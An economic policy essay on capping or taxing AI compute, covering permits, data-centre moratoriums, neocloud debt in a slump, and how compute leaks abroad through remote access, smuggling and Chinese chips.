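Trading permits changes who uses the compute, but the initial allocation determines who profits. Free permits don't necessarily keep prices low for customers. European power companies received most of their carbon allowances free until 2013, but added the allowances' value to electricity prices and made large windfall profits. AI developers could do the same with token prices.

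A cap on research alone would create a smaller scarcity rent, because chips could still serve customers. If an hour of chip time is worth $5 to a developer for research and a customer would pay $3 for it, a permit to use that hour for research is worth at most $2.

Permits also give some companies a reason to lobby against loosening the limit in a slump, even if they opposed the limit in the boom. A permit loses its value when the government lifts the cap, which hurts any company that bought one or borrowed against it. Annual permits would reduce this problem because they would soon expire anyway.

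A moratorium on new data centres gives the owners of existing ones the extra profit that comes from scarcity. Some towns have begun to claim a share of this profit in return for allowing construction. Tom's Hardware's *Trump wants to ban US companies from building overseas data centers* reports that New York State recommends asking developers for $1 million of community investment per megawatt. One developer elsewhere has offered $10,000 to each household.

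New York's figure is small compared with the chips' rental income. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, a megawatt runs about 700 of them. At $3 an hour each, they rent for about $18 million a year, so the figure equals around three weeks of rental income. This rough calculation assumes the chips are always busy. Developers could probably pay much more and still build.

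### From a tax to a missed loan payment

Many neoclouds borrow to buy their chips, so a brake that reduces their income also affects their lenders. SMM found an eight-chip H100 server for sale at 3.4 million yuan in September, when the highest monthly rent in the Yangtze River Delta was 85,000 yuan. At that rent, the server pays for itself in 40 months, ignoring running costs.

Suppose a neocloud borrows 70% of the purchase price for four years at 8% interest and spends 15,000 yuan a month on electricity and space. Its total expenses, including loan payments, are about 73,000 yuan a month, which leaves it 12,000. If sellers bore most of a 20% tax, its monthly income would fall to about 72,000 yuan, slightly too little to cover these expenses even in a boom.

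A neocloud would presumably cancel its next chip order. The chipmaker's sales would hardly change at first if other customers were waiting, as they were in 2026. Its prices would fall only if enough neoclouds cancelled to exhaust the waiting list. By then, the chipmaker might have ordered memory and factory time for chips that no longer had buyers.

If a slump reduces rental prices by 40%, the neocloud earns 51,000 yuan if the government lifts the tax and about 43,000 if it doesn't. Lifting the tax reduces the monthly shortfall by about a quarter, from 30,000 to 22,000 yuan, but the company still can't pay its lender. A release of this size mainly helps companies that are only just in trouble.

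Long leases could protect the neocloud for a while, since its customers have promised to keep paying. The risk then moves to the customers. If one of them is an AI startup that depends on new investment, it may go bankrupt and return the chips during the slump.

Investors were worried about this kind of debt even before any brake. Asianet Newsable reports that shares of the neoclouds CoreWeave and Nebius fell sharply in the autumn, although rental prices were rising. In the same period, Elon Musk said SpaceX had secured $40 billion of debt for chips and data centres. BCG, a consultancy, thinks a more liquid compute market would lower data centres' borrowing costs. This seems plausible, because lenders could use futures to hedge against falling rental prices, but cheaper loans would also make booms larger.

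### Old chips and cheap purchases in a slump

The value of old chips depends on how long they remain worth running. In late 2025, the investor Michael Burry accused the largest cloud companies of overstating that time to make their profits look better, according to World Journal. If a company writes off a $30,000 chip evenly over six years, its accounts still value the chip at $15,000 after three years, compared with $7,500 if it writes the chip off over four. Rental prices in 2026 support the longer lives, but those prices result from a shortage, and a slump could quickly prove Burry right.

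A moratorium or a tax on new chips makes existing chips scarcer and more valuable. Loosening either one makes new chips easier or cheaper to get, so existing chips lose value. Lenders often accept chips as security for loans, so loosening in a slump could hurt the lenders it was supposed to help. A tax on using compute instead lowers the value of existing chips, and removing it raises their value again. A government that wants to steady the market would therefore do better to lift a tax on using compute than a tax on new chips.

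Lifting a limit on research could steady the market more, since developers would rent the idle chips, which would support prices for struggling sellers. But it would also help the developers with the most cash get further ahead. If bankrupt neoclouds sold their servers for 40% of the original price, a developer that could previously afford 100 servers could buy 250, just as the government allowed it to use them for research.

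Something similar happened after the telecoms boom of the 1990s. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide fibre-optic network, went bankrupt in 2002 with reported assets of more than $22 billion. A Singaporean company then bought 61.5% of it for $250 million. But fibre lasts for decades, while AI chips lose much of their value within a few years, so companies that bought chips cheaply in an AI slump would need to use them quickly. That makes a sudden burst of training more likely.

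Officials could lift taxes on compute, which would help all owners of chips, but keep a cap on research at each leading developer, which would stop the strongest from putting all their cheap chips into new models. Ramzanali's proposed public cloud would also help, because the government would compete for the bankrupt companies' data centres. Even with all these measures, most of the chips would probably end up with companies that had avoided debt in the boom.

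### How compute could leak abroad

Leakage can begin before any company moves a data centre. Suppose, for illustration, that the world's chipmakers can deliver exactly 100 chips, of which Americans buy 70 and foreigners 30, and that the demand elasticity is 1 everywhere. If the United States taxes its own buyers at 20%, sellers lower their pre-tax price by 12%. American purchases fall to 66 and foreign purchases rise to 34, so total compute stays the same.

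Export controls can keep chips out of a country, but companies there can still use them remotely. According to Tom's Hardware, Chinese developers have used Nvidia chips that the United States bans from export to China by sending their data to foreign data centres that have them. This is good evidence that a limit based on where chips are will miss remote users.

The American government has begun to respond. On 16 November 2026 it issued rules to restrict remote access to advanced American chips and servers, The Straits Times reported in *Trump says he plans to penalise US tech companies*. The House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act for the same purpose in January, but the bill stalled in the Senate. Nvidia has also warned data-centre operators that at least 51% of their customers should come from outside China. If operators applied that share to chips instead of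 customers, a site with 100,000 chips could still make up to 49,000 available to Chinese customers.

On 20 November President Trump said American technology companies would face "a tremendous tax" if they built AI data centres in other countries. He gave no details and said he hadn't yet told his officials. Tom's Hardware reports that he would prefer to prevent such projects altogether, partly because he thinks China would take over the data centres. Only Congress can impose a tax, and Democrats will control both chambers from January, so the proposal may never become law.

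A tax on building data centres abroad would make an American limit on AI compute harder to avoid. Trump isn't proposing such a limit, because he wants more data centres in the United States. But combined with local opposition, the tax could itself limit construction. More than 500 moratoriums on data centres now exist across the country, and a company that can't get permission at home and must pay heavily to build abroad may build less.

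The tax could also shift customers to foreign cloud companies. Some governments require companies to keep their citizens' data within the country, and distant servers respond more slowly, so some customers need data centres nearby. If American cloud companies couldn't build them, foreign ones would serve those customers on chips that American auditors have no right to inspect.

Less compute would escape a limit applied to developers than one applied to data centres. Under felipecalerof's principle, compute counts towards a company's limit if the company controls it or pays for it, so chips that an American developer rented in Norway for research would count towards its American allowance. The principle doesn't cover developers based outside the US, and it fails if nobody tells the regulator about the chips.

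Smuggled and second-hand chips could escape a regulator's attention. IntuitionLabs cites a Financial Times report that export-restricted Nvidia chips more than doubled in price on China's black market. The higher price suggests that the controls make these chips hard to get, but it also makes smuggling more profitable. Owners of old chips can sell them second-hand, and even Nvidia's V100, which is almost ten years old, can run some medium-sized language models. A few such chips are harmless, but a regulator that counted only new ones would gradually lose track of the total.

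Chinese-made chips may become the largest gap in the limits. In September, SMM reported an offer of 158 servers with the Chinese 910C chip at 66,000 yuan a month each, close to the 69,000 yuan for a server with Nvidia's H800. The chips may not be equally good for training, but customers evidently have an alternative that American export controls or an American tax would not directly affect.
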